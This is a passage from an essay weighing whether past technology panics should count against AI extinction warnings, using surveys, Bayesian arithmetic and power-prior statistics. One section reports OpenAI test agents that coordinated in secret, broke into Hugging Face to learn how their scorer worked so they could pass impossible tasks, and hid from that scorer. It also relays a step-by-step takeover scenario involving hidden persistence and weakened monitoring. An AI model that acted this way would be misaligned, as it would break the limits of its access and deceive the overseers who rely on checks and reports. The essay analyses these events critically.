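| Still open | Mirror bacteria will cause fatal infections worldwide (2024) | Collapse, possibly extinction | Nothing yet; scientists are holding back |

Specialists or events have refuted six of the fourteen warnings and confirmed none, which supports the sceptic. But five concern the use of weapons in war, and a single nuclear war would probably show whether three of those were right, so the list contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. The recombinant DNA warning could also count as refuted, since the tests suggest that the feared epidemics would not have happened anyway.

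Only three refuted warnings claimed that everyone would die, which is a very small sample. If 63 percent of all such warnings were true, the chance that three picked at random would all be false is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent. Three false warnings are therefore consistent with a rate of true ones anywhere from zero to more than half. This calculation also doesn't account for the fact that nobody would have survived to record a true warning.

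All three were also claims about physics or chemistry that specialists could check without waiting for the disaster. The warnings that have gone unresolved longest depend on what governments will do with existing weapons, which no calculation has settled. The warning about AI combines both kinds of question, because it depends on how the systems behave and on how companies and governments choose to use them.

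## Which harms AI warnings claim

The alarm about AI covers several dangers, whereas each of the fourteen warnings above was about one. People who say they worry about AI may fear that they will lose their jobs, that children will confide in chatbots, that students will cheat, that the police will track everyone's face, that nobody will know which videos are real, or that a machine will kill us all. Past technology panics closely match some of these fears but not others.

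### What the public fears

Several recent surveys show how common each fear is. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask Americans about 20 possible harms from AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general, and its *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares several countries. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports on AI in daily life, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the same survey's results on jobs. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The table shortens the survey questions.

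| Survey | Who answered | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November and December 2025 | Which of these harms from AI worry you, at least somewhat? | Job loss 64%; people unable to think for themselves 56%; misinformation 52%; AI "going rogue" between 25% and 50% |
| YouGov, United States | Americans, March 2026 | Do these effects of technology concern you, very much or somewhat? | Misinformation 84%; privacy 83%; children's development 79%; government surveillance 76%; end of the human race 41% |
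| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years? | Fewer 71%; little difference 10%; more 5% |
| Jain | 3,008 registered US voters, May and June 2026 | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? Which two issues matter most? | Extinction likely 27%; AI among the top two issues 6% |
| YouGov, several Western countries | Residents of each country | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | Nuclear war 53–65%; robots or AI 9–16% |

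Only the top three harms worried a majority of Anthropic's respondents, and every harm worried at least a quarter, which gives the range for "going rogue". Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second point or higher on a five-point scale as worried, which makes all its figures high. But the same threshold applied to every harm, so the order is more reliable than the percentages. Job loss comes first, which is not a result an AI company would obviously choose to publish.

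The figures for extinction run from 9 to 41 percent mainly because the questions differ. YouGov's American question asked about concern rather than probability, and people can be concerned about a disaster they think very unlikely. Its international question let respondents choose at most three threats from a list that included AI and nuclear war. Among the 1,128 US adults asked that question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

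Jain's poll is the most puzzling. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2 percent thought it likely and ranked AI in their top two. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, against about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how much AI mattered to a voter. Perhaps some voters who expect extinction think nothing can be done. Others may have used "likely" as Ehrenburg used "wipe out the world", to express disgust or unease. In YouGov's 2026 interviews with UK residents, a man in the North West concluded, "It will all end in chaos", but he was complaining about manipulated news and social media, which is a claim of social harm.

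Pew's long-running question is similarly hard to interpret. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared. The question therefore cannot separate people who had begun to fear extinction from those who had begun to fear for their jobs.

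### One word for many fears

Anthropic points out that its respondents' most common fears all have precedents. Automation cost people jobs, smartphones made people dependent, and social media spread misinformation. The fear of dependence also resembles the old alarms about novels and television in that the worriers mostly seem to fear for other people or for the future. About a fifth of the respondents who worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Another possible reason for this gap is that heavy users are bad judges of their own dependence.

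Past technology panics are a reasonable reference class for most of what the public fears about AI. Those fears could still be right, since some old alarms about jobs and customs came true, but a sceptic can reasonably ask why this time should be different. The comparison misleads when someone applies a conclusion drawn from the fears that fit it to the fears that don't.

Luccioni and LaCroix shift from one claimed harm to another when they explain why scholars call public anxiety about AI a moral panic. They begin with the often exaggerated fear of AI companions, and within a few sentences they are describing a panic about superintelligence and existential risk. Studies of lonely people and their chatbots are not evidence about whether a future system would escape human control. The slip is surprising because Luccioni and LaCroix's main complaint is that "AI" has no single meaning and that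 critics move from one sense to another without saying so. They also have arguments against the extinction warning that don't depend on the companion example.

Lichtenberg (2026) makes the same mistake in favor of the warning in the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg wrote that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly" and treated the 100 million views as 100 million accounts that had shown politicians what they could now say.

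But he also gives a good reason to doubt that the crowd was speaking about extinction. Coxon's argument was not new, but most Americans had come to oppose new data centres, and 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates. A person who is angry about a power bill may share a post that calls AI companies reckless. Counting that person as a believer in the extinction warning would be like counting everyone who disliked road dust as a follower of Ehrenburg. The same mistake is possible with street protests. Luccioni and LaCroix describe placards about killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water that chatbots use, and a campaigner could present the whole march as a protest against extinction.

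Lichtenberg then describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is evidence neither for nor against his warning.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics think that mixing extinction with other harms in AI warnings is itself harmful, because attention to extinction takes attention away from damage that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of "actual risks".

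Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, thought most signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* believed that runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unpredictable scientific advance. If so, they argued, governments should first deal with inequality, loss of freedom and the misuse of AI by people, which they can reduce now. They added that any signatory who thought existing systems might kill everyone should be calling for their elimination.

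In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how a focus on extinction might distract from AI's present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy each other in choosing what to attend to. Rules written for a future superintelligence may also work badly now. For example, limits on publishing AI models might slow the spread of a dangerous system, but they would make it harder to see how companies' models work and easier for a few firms to dominate.

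Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on ordinary readers. These two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were in the United States except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance and could not choose a convenient hypothesis after seeing the results. Each experiment had the same steps:

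1. The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. The fourth group read nothing.
2. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would react to the content and not to differences in writing.
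3. Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each, the second asked how likely each was within ten years and how great its impact would be, and the third asked all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people less worried about present harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The rise in the third was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses.

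One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). There was no drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests we should expect an occasional chance result.

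Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm, if they happened, as roughly equal. Hardly anyone can believe that bias in software would matter as much as the end of humanity, so participants may not have taken the catastrophic statements literally. The same is plausible for Jain's voters.

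The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public care less about jobs and bias. But they don't test what Richards and colleagues described, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliament has to leave some bills out. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage. The evidence on governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. The international summit Britain held the next month focused on the extreme risks.

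### Does it advertise?

The other common criticism is that extinction warnings help sell AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made both criticisms in Undark in 2023. He wrote that companies give up far less by talking about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs. They also gain from looking powerful: "Doomsaying is great marketing." He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere.

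Luccioni and LaCroix, who also think the alarm works as marketing, call it an inverted moral panic. They argue that the heads of the leading laboratories are condemning their own product, whereas in a usual moral panic outsiders condemn a marginal group, and that the villain is an imaginary version of the software that can do anything. They add that fear of catastrophe can justify licences and compliance costs that large firms can afford and small competitors cannot. Lazar and colleagues had made a similar objection to the industry leaders who signed the statement, comparing them to people who profit from bringing fire and want the public to trust them as firefighters.

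AI executives differ from their predecessors in warning about their own technology. Railway directors did not warn passengers about railway madness, and the nearest precedent is Edison, who warned about his rival's electric current rather than his own. If executives would issue an extinction warning whether or not AI was dangerous, their warnings should count for little as evidence of danger.

Some warnings come from people who don't gain by them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Coxon gave up his job. Interests can also lead people to dismiss the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote with Richards that it was an illusion, was a vice president at Google. If the companies meant to win the public over, they have done badly, since only 15 percent of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use the technology.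 Investors may be a better audience. A speaker's motive helps us decide how far to trust the speaker, but engineers could find out whether a warning is correct without knowing who first made it.

### A small loss of control in July 2026

Loss-of-control claims belong between the social harms and extinction. Like extinction, loss of control hardly featured in past panics, apart from Butler's half-serious letter. But it can happen on a small scale first, as job loss can, where people can study it. Critics often treat loss of control and extinction as a single fear. Luccioni and LaCroix, for example, write of a hypothetical system that might "elude human control (and wipe out humanity as a whole)".

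In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in the attack. Many had tasks that were mistakenly impossible, and were trying to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Some of their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI did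 not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, though METR said the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable.

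Several critics thought the public had drawn the wrong lesson from the break-in. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines let the company escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to describing the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy, and to words such as "wanting", which assume an inner life that nobody has shown they have. A commentator in Lawfare said the breach had become "a product demo", but did not think OpenAI had staged it.

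These criticisms are probably right that OpenAI was careless. But they weaken the loss-of-control claim less than they seem to, because that claim is partly a prediction that companies will be careless with systems they don't fully understand. OpenAI was also not the only firm with this problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar escapes, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

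The break-in meets half of the definition of a loss-of-control claim. The agents acted against their developers' wishes, but the episode did not put them beyond correction. It also weakens Calo's 2023 argument that there was "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. Three years later, successors to those programs defeated some efforts to contain them, though they showed no sign of hostility to people.

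A small real case is not enough to tell a sound warning from a panic, since panics in Cohen's model also start with one. The Victorian "railway madman" was real, but the train probably didn't cause his disturbance. The New York lineman was killed by the wires, but they never threatened anyone far away. The danger that harmed the Japanese fishermen in 1954 did grow with the size and number of nuclear bombs, though probably not to the point of extinction. So we need to know whether the supposed cause really produced the small harm, and whether it could also produce the large one.

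In the July incident, training really had produced agents that cooperated to get a passing score by means their developers had not allowed. Whether that could grow into a permanent loss of control is much less certain, and the incident should change some people's minds more than others'. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day permanently escape control. She thinks an incident like July's would be 90 percent likely if AI is heading that way and 45 percent likely if it isn't, because careless testing could also cause one. Her estimate should rise to about 18 percent. If she agrees with Khlaaf so strongly that she puts both likelihoods at 90 percent, her estimate should stay at 10 percent.

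In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or read an answer file. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from that cheating to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she describes, agents first set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. The company hands over more of its work until the agents control how it builds its next systems, and governments and armies that depend on those systems lose the power to resist.

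Cotra's comparison with six months earlier is fair, and it shows how quickly the behaviour had grown in scale and coordination. Her percentage is harder to defend, because nobody knows how long the rest of the route is, and only the early part resembles what happened in July. The agents hid from an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their methods, and Cotra herself says they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. One reader of her essay suggested a plainer description, that a system trying hard to finish its task will sometimes find concealment useful. This would also describe a system that learned to conceal things from people, so it is less reassuring than the reader may have intended. But the later steps, in which a company and then governments fail to notice or respond, depend on human decisions, and the July transcripts contain no evidence about those.

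## How far evidence from one kind of alarm carries over to another

Most of the public's fears about AI have many precedents, but the fear of extinction has few. A sceptic who cites the many precedents against the extinction warning is applying evidence about one kind of alarm to another. How much that evidence is worth depends on what the sceptic uses it to estimate.

### Two different rates

A history of panics might help us estimate how often harmless technologies draw alarm, or how often technologies cause extinction. Remarks like Guo's about trains and electricity conflate the two. The argument is that people have been frightened many times and we are all still here.

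The panic over comic books adds nothing to what we know about how often technologies kill everyone. Humanity survived comics, but it also survived technologies that caused no panic, such as the safety pin. Wertham predicted that comics would cause juvenile delinquency, not extinction, so his critics can at most say he was wrong about delinquency. Nearly all the alarms in the table of past panics also predicted harms short of extinction, so they are evidence only about how easily people take fright at harmless things.

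A different argument deals with how often technologies cause extinction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sketches it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. As one candidate for the best version of Cowen's case for calm, Alexander suggested that "the base rate for things killing humanity is very low", so anyone who predicts extinction needs a strong argument. This reasoning would be just as strong if nobody had ever worried about a new technology. Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 percent, so he evidently thought the arguments for danger were strong.

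Even the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless technologies that caused a panic, is hard to estimate from a list of panics. Forty unfounded panics among 80 harmless technologies would be a rate of 50 percent, but forty among 400 would be 10 percent. Collections of old newspaper scares give only the number of panics, because newspapers don't report that an invention worried nobody.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

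Bayes' rule shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. It gives the probability that a danger is real once people have raised the alarm:

P(danger given alarm) = P(alarm given danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

The top of the fraction is the probability that a technology is dangerous and also draws alarm. The bottom is the probability that it draws alarm at all, dangerous or not. Both come from the rule for the probability that two things are true together. Kucharski uses this rule in *Small hallucinations, big problems* to show how a small risk of error in an AI system can produce an overwhelming number of false positives when the system is used on a large scale.

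Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that 90 of those 100 draw alarm. The share of alarms that point to a real danger then depends on how many of the 900 harmless technologies also draw alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless technologies that draw alarm | Dangerous technologies that draw alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 10% |
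| 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 90 | 83% |

If the false-alarm rate is 90 percent, people are as likely to panic over a harmless technology as over a dangerous one, so their panic is no evidence either way and the estimated chance of danger stays at 10 percent. If the rate is 50 percent, panic raises the estimate to about 17 percent, and if the rate is 10 percent, panic raises it to 50 percent.

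A sceptic and a believer could accept every figure in this example and still disagree about which row describes extinction claims. The sceptic prefers a high rate because he thinks people make such claims as easily as they raise scares about novels. The believer thinks specialists rarely warn of extinction over something harmless. The history of consumer panics supports the believer here, since even critics who could imagine the end of the world, like Wertham, did not predict it.

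If the believer is right that harmless technologies hardly ever draw extinction warnings, such a warning is itself a reason for concern. This is a stronger conclusion than most people seek when they object that past panics claimed a different harm, since they usually want only to remove a reason for calm. The strength of that reason for concern depends on the probability assigned before the warning, and 10 percent is very high for the chance that a new technology could kill everyone. Starting from 1 in 1,000, if 10 percent of harmless technologies draw extinction warnings, a warning raises the probability to only about 0.9 percent.

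Many readers won't know which rate to believe. Suppose one of them gives even odds to 50 percent and 10 percent. Her answer should be 25 percent, not the average of the answers for the two rates, 17 and 50 percent, which is about 33 percent. An alarm has a 54 percent chance of occurring if people panic easily and an 18 percent chance if they don't, so after hearing one she should think it three times as likely that people panic easily as that they don't.

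### Counting old panics at a discount

The discount weight can also be applied by counting old cases directly. Suppose a person expects one alarm in ten to be justified, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen ten alarms, one of them justified. She then learns of forty unfounded panics. If each counts as a full case, she has seen fifty alarms with one justified, and her estimate falls to 2 percent. If each counts as a quarter of a case, the forty are worth ten, and her estimate falls to one in twenty, or 5 percent. If they count for nothing, her estimate stays at 10 percent.

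In general, her estimate is 1 / (10 + 40 × weight), so it stays at 10 percent only if the weight is 0, the "inapplicable" reading. Using the result as a prior in Bayes' rule would count the alarm twice, because the 10 percent is already her estimate for an alarm that people have raised.

The answer depends on where she starts and on how firmly she holds that view:

| Starting expectation | Weight 1 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0 |
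|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, worth ten cases | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 in 10, worth a hundred cases | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 in 2, worth ten cases | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 in 2, worth two cases | 2% | 8% | 50% |

Someone who firmly believes that one alarm in ten is justified has little reason to argue about the weight, because forty panics can lower her estimate only from 10 percent to 7. For someone who starts at even odds and holds that view loosely, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the weight. Two people can therefore agree on the weight and still reach very different estimates, as the middle column shows.

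The simple count also implies that, at a fixed weight of 0.25, four thousand panics over novels, bicycles and the like would lower the first person's estimate to about 0.1 percent. It is hard to believe that any number of such panics could settle whether AI is dangerous.

### What statisticians do about the weight

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they run a small drug trial and already have results from an older trial. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for borrowing from old data. The basic method, the power prior, gives the old results less weight. At a weight of 0.25, for example, data from 40 old patients count as data from roughly 10. Chen and colleagues warn that careless borrowing biases the result and makes false positives more common, so many newer methods lower the weight automatically when the old and new results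 conflict.

How low should it go? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula. For cases with a yes-or-no outcome, it is:

best weight = 1 / (1 + 2 × N × D)

N is the number of old cases, and D measures how differently the old and new cases behave. If they behave alike, D is zero and the best weight for each old case is 1. If D is above zero, the best weight falls as N grows, and the old cases together are never worth more than 1 / (2 × D) new cases.

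This removes the implausible consequence. If 0.25 is the right weight for forty panics, D is 0.0375, and the formula gives a weight of about 0.03 for four hundred. At these weights, four hundred panics count as about 13 cases, and four thousand also count as about 13. The first person's estimate can therefore never fall below about 4 percent, however many old scares a sceptic finds. Reznik also found that using twice the best weight does little damage, so a rough estimate of D is enough for his purposes.

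The formula only illustrates the point here, because Reznik assumed that the analyst would collect many new observations. The other methods need new results too. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, compared two sets of results on the same pair of antibiotics for the same kind of diarrhoea. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that, for a common family of models, the weight estimated from the data shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates if the old and new data differ at all. Reznik thinks this is appropriate, because the total amount borrowed settles at the limit instead of falling to zero.

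Nobody can set the weight for AI this way, because no extinction warning about AI has an outcome yet, and only three warnings that everyone would die have been refuted. To find D, we would need to know how often extinction warnings prove right, which is what we set out to learn. The weight has to come from an argument about what causes the two kinds of alarm and which past cases belong with AI.

### The reference class problem

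Every case belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can be common in one and rare in another. An insurer estimating the chance that a twenty-year-old nurse from a small village will crash her car can look up the crash rate for twenty-year-olds, nurses or village drivers, and will probably get three different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Many philosophers used to think that the reference class problem troubled only those who define probability as a frequency. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it troubles nearly everyone. He found that each of the main rival theories, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, either has its own version of the problem or gives people no real guidance about what to believe. Part of his solution was to treat every probability as conditional. A twenty-year-old nurse then has one chance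 of crashing given that she is twenty and another given that she is a nurse, but no single chance overall. That clears up what a probability is, but Hájek conceded that her insurer still has to decide which one to rely on.

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases for which there are reliable statistics. By that rule, past extinction warnings are a better comparison for AI than technology alarms in general, and warnings from a technology's own specialists are better than those from outsiders. But each narrower class contains fewer cases, and one that matches the AI warning in every important respect contains only that warning.

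An insurer with a million customers can see which way of grouping them best predicts crashes and correct its mistakes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a group when people make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether AI will end humanity is an individual case, so we cannot correct our choice of group through repeated predictions.

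People can pick a reference class that suits their view. A sceptic who picks technology panics will find that none of the warnings came true, because a panic is by definition a false alarm. Someone who fears AI can pick the animals that lost out when humans became more capable than them. The sceptic can also suspect that "those panics claimed a different harm" is an excuse to discard forty embarrassing cases.

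It is sometimes fair to suspect that people separate extinction warnings from past technology panics only because it suits their argument, but there are two ways to check. They should have a reason to think that harmless technologies draw the two kinds of alarm at different rates, and they should apply the same distinction to cases they would like to keep as evidence. The kind of harm claimed passes the first check, because harmless technologies seem to have drawn claims of social harm often and claims of extinction hardly ever. A distinction between alarms that began in winter and alarms that began in summer would fail it. The second check is more difficult for people who fear AI, because they would also have to give up tobacco and leaded petrol, which they like to cite as dangers that people took too lightly.

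A reader can weight several classes of past alarms instead of choosing just one. Chen and colleagues describe methods that give each old data set its own weight, and one that decides patient by patient how much old data to use. A reader could count each of the six refuted warnings in the table of collapse and extinction warnings as 0.5 of a case and each of 34 consumer panics as 0.1. Together they would count as 6.4 cases, which would lower an estimate that started at 10 percent to about 6 percent. The reader could still choose weights that favor a preferred answer, but would have to state them, so others could see how much the estimate depends on them.

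### Alexander on coffee

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Alexander criticised the practice of picking convenient examples. He was answering a social media thread whose argument, as he summarised it, was that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

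Alexander then looked for a better version of the thread's bad argument. The point might have been that most technologies turn out well, but people who argue this way also cite global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. Or it might have been that prophecies of doom always fail. Alexander replied that those two alarms were never predictions that everyone would die, and that predictions of mass death have come true, as with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A commenter on the essay knew a sceptic who would answer that nobody predicted any of those disasters far enough ahead to count, which seems reasonable at least for the plague.

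The coffee story might instead be there only to remind readers of all the other scares that came to nothing. But readers also know of dangers that people ignored, and Alexander's examples include tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He wrote that anyone using past panics as a rule of thumb would have to show that needless panic is more common than needless complacency. He admitted that almost nobody meets this standard, and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90 percent of public discussion.

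His most useful point is that the weight of an example depends on how it was chosen. Suppose someone who wants Russia to win its war with Ukraine points out that Russia has good tanks. A war has a hundred such aspects, and a partisan could find a good one for either army, so the remark is almost no evidence. The same fact would count for a little if the speaker had picked an aspect at random. Likewise, the coffee example would count for something only if the person who raised it had surveyed past worries without bias and happened to land on it.

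The same point follows from Bayes' rule for a whole list. A sceptic with a newspaper archive could find forty foolish scares whether 2 percent or 60 percent of all alarms were justified, so the list can't help anyone decide between those rates. If a fair sample contained ten justified alarms along with the forty, each at full weight, the person who began with the equivalent of one justified alarm in ten would now have eleven in sixty, and her estimate would rise to 18 percent.

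Alexander doubted that even a fair sample of past alarms would matter much, because we have so much other evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous. His argument is convincing for coffee, which people have drunk for centuries, but less so for AI, because specialists who have studied the technical evidence for years still disagree. A rough estimate from past alarms is more useful when the direct evidence is unsettled.

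Alexander found the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander enjoyed the story, then realised it was another hand-picked mistake. His objection doesn't depend on what kind of harm people feared, so it applies equally to a hand-picked list of failed extinction warnings.

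### One appetite for alarm

The best case for giving past technology panics some weight when judging extinction warnings is that the same human appetite for alarm produces both. Several of Alexander's readers made versions of this argument in the comments.

Older people may complain in every generation that the young are getting worse, whatever the young are really like. If so, the complaint is no evidence about the young, and we should measure how they are doing instead of asking their elders. Likewise, an alarm that people would raise over any new technology would be no evidence about the dangers of a particular one.

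Another reader suggested that the real rule of thumb is to distrust threats from people who gain if you believe them. He mentioned Herman Melville's story of a salesman who turns up in a thunderstorm to sell lightning rods. Coffee fits this rule rather well, since the kings and alcohol sellers who opposed it had their own reasons. The rule doesn't depend on technology or the kind of harm, so it carries over easily to AI. But it applies only to those who profit from the warning, and some people who warn about AI have given up jobs to do so.

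A third went further and argued that since most predicted disasters never happen and most real ones come as a surprise, a prediction of doom should lower our estimate of its probability. Under Bayes' rule, this is true only if people are more likely to raise the alarm over harmless technologies than over dangerous ones. If they raised it over 50 percent of harmless technologies and 45 percent of dangerous ones, the 10 percent estimate would fall to about 9. It would be strange if people were worse than chance at spotting danger, and even then the effect would be small.

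In their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins replied by looking for patterns that distinguish accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones. They think that some cultures are especially prone to apocalyptic thinking, and they treat a workable solution as a mark of a legitimate concern. This is a better method than telling one story about coffee, because critics can check the patterns. But a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it, as plague was for most of history. And people who choose their criteria after they know how the old cases turned out can nearly always find some that fit.

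An unbiased survey would also have to decide how to score a disaster that people may have prevented. In the late 1990s programmers repaired much of the software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong, and some people now remember the "Y2K bug" as a hoax. One of Alexander's readers recalled that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare and still suffered little damage, which suggests that the alarm was exaggerated. Another thought those businesses might have been using ready-made programs that the makers had already fixed. The survey would count the alarm as a failure if the danger was exaggerated, and as a success if the repairs prevented the damage.

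None of these replies shows how strong the shared appetite for alarm is, but giving evidence from one kind of alarm zero weight in judging another would require certainty that no such appetite exists. Haldane feared both new weapons and hereditary decline, which is some evidence that it does exist.

### Different claimants, mechanisms and tests

The best argument for giving past technology panics almost no weight in judging extinction warnings is that the two kinds of alarm come from different people, describe different mechanisms and are tested in different ways.

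The clearest difference is in who gives the warnings. Kings, clergymen, doctors and a psychiatrist warned about coffee, novels, railways and comics, none of which they had helped to invent, whereas Hinton and Bengio did much to invent modern AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the people who warn of extinction, still grants that they have far more intellectual authority than AI's other opponents. One of Alexander's readers thought that panic among important people who know little about a subject explains most ordinary fears about AI, but not those of Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The reader thought these three were most like the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that nuclear weapons could end humanity.

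Expert support for a warning reduces the weight that past panics deserve, but not to zero, because experts have been wrong before, as they were about degeneration theory. AI researchers have also been wrong about their own field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was too optimistic, not too alarmed, but his mistake deserves more weight than any alarm about coffee because it came from the same profession and concerned the same technology. It is a reason to distrust confident dates, including those in warnings.

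The sceptic's argument is about the people who become alarmed rather than the technologies, so it matters less than it first seems that comics could never have reached everyone, as a cause of extinction would have to. This difference in mechanism affects the weight of evidence from past panics only if people need a plausible mechanism before they will claim extinction. The comics panic suggests that they do, at least to some extent.

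Millions of train journeys showed that speed did not drive passengers insane, but nobody can test an extinction claim in the same way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that the best-known book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They were also writing eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event that provided some evidence for the early steps of the book's warning, though not for extinction.

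People who give past panics almost no weight in judging extinction warnings can argue that experience refuted the old fears and has not refuted this one. But the lack of a test also supports the sceptics, because nothing would correct a mistaken fear of extinction in the way that passengers arriving sane ended the fear of railway madness. If the same appetite for alarm lies behind both kinds of fear, it should distort people's judgement most where the claims are hardest to check.

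## Whether humanity's survival counts against extinction warnings

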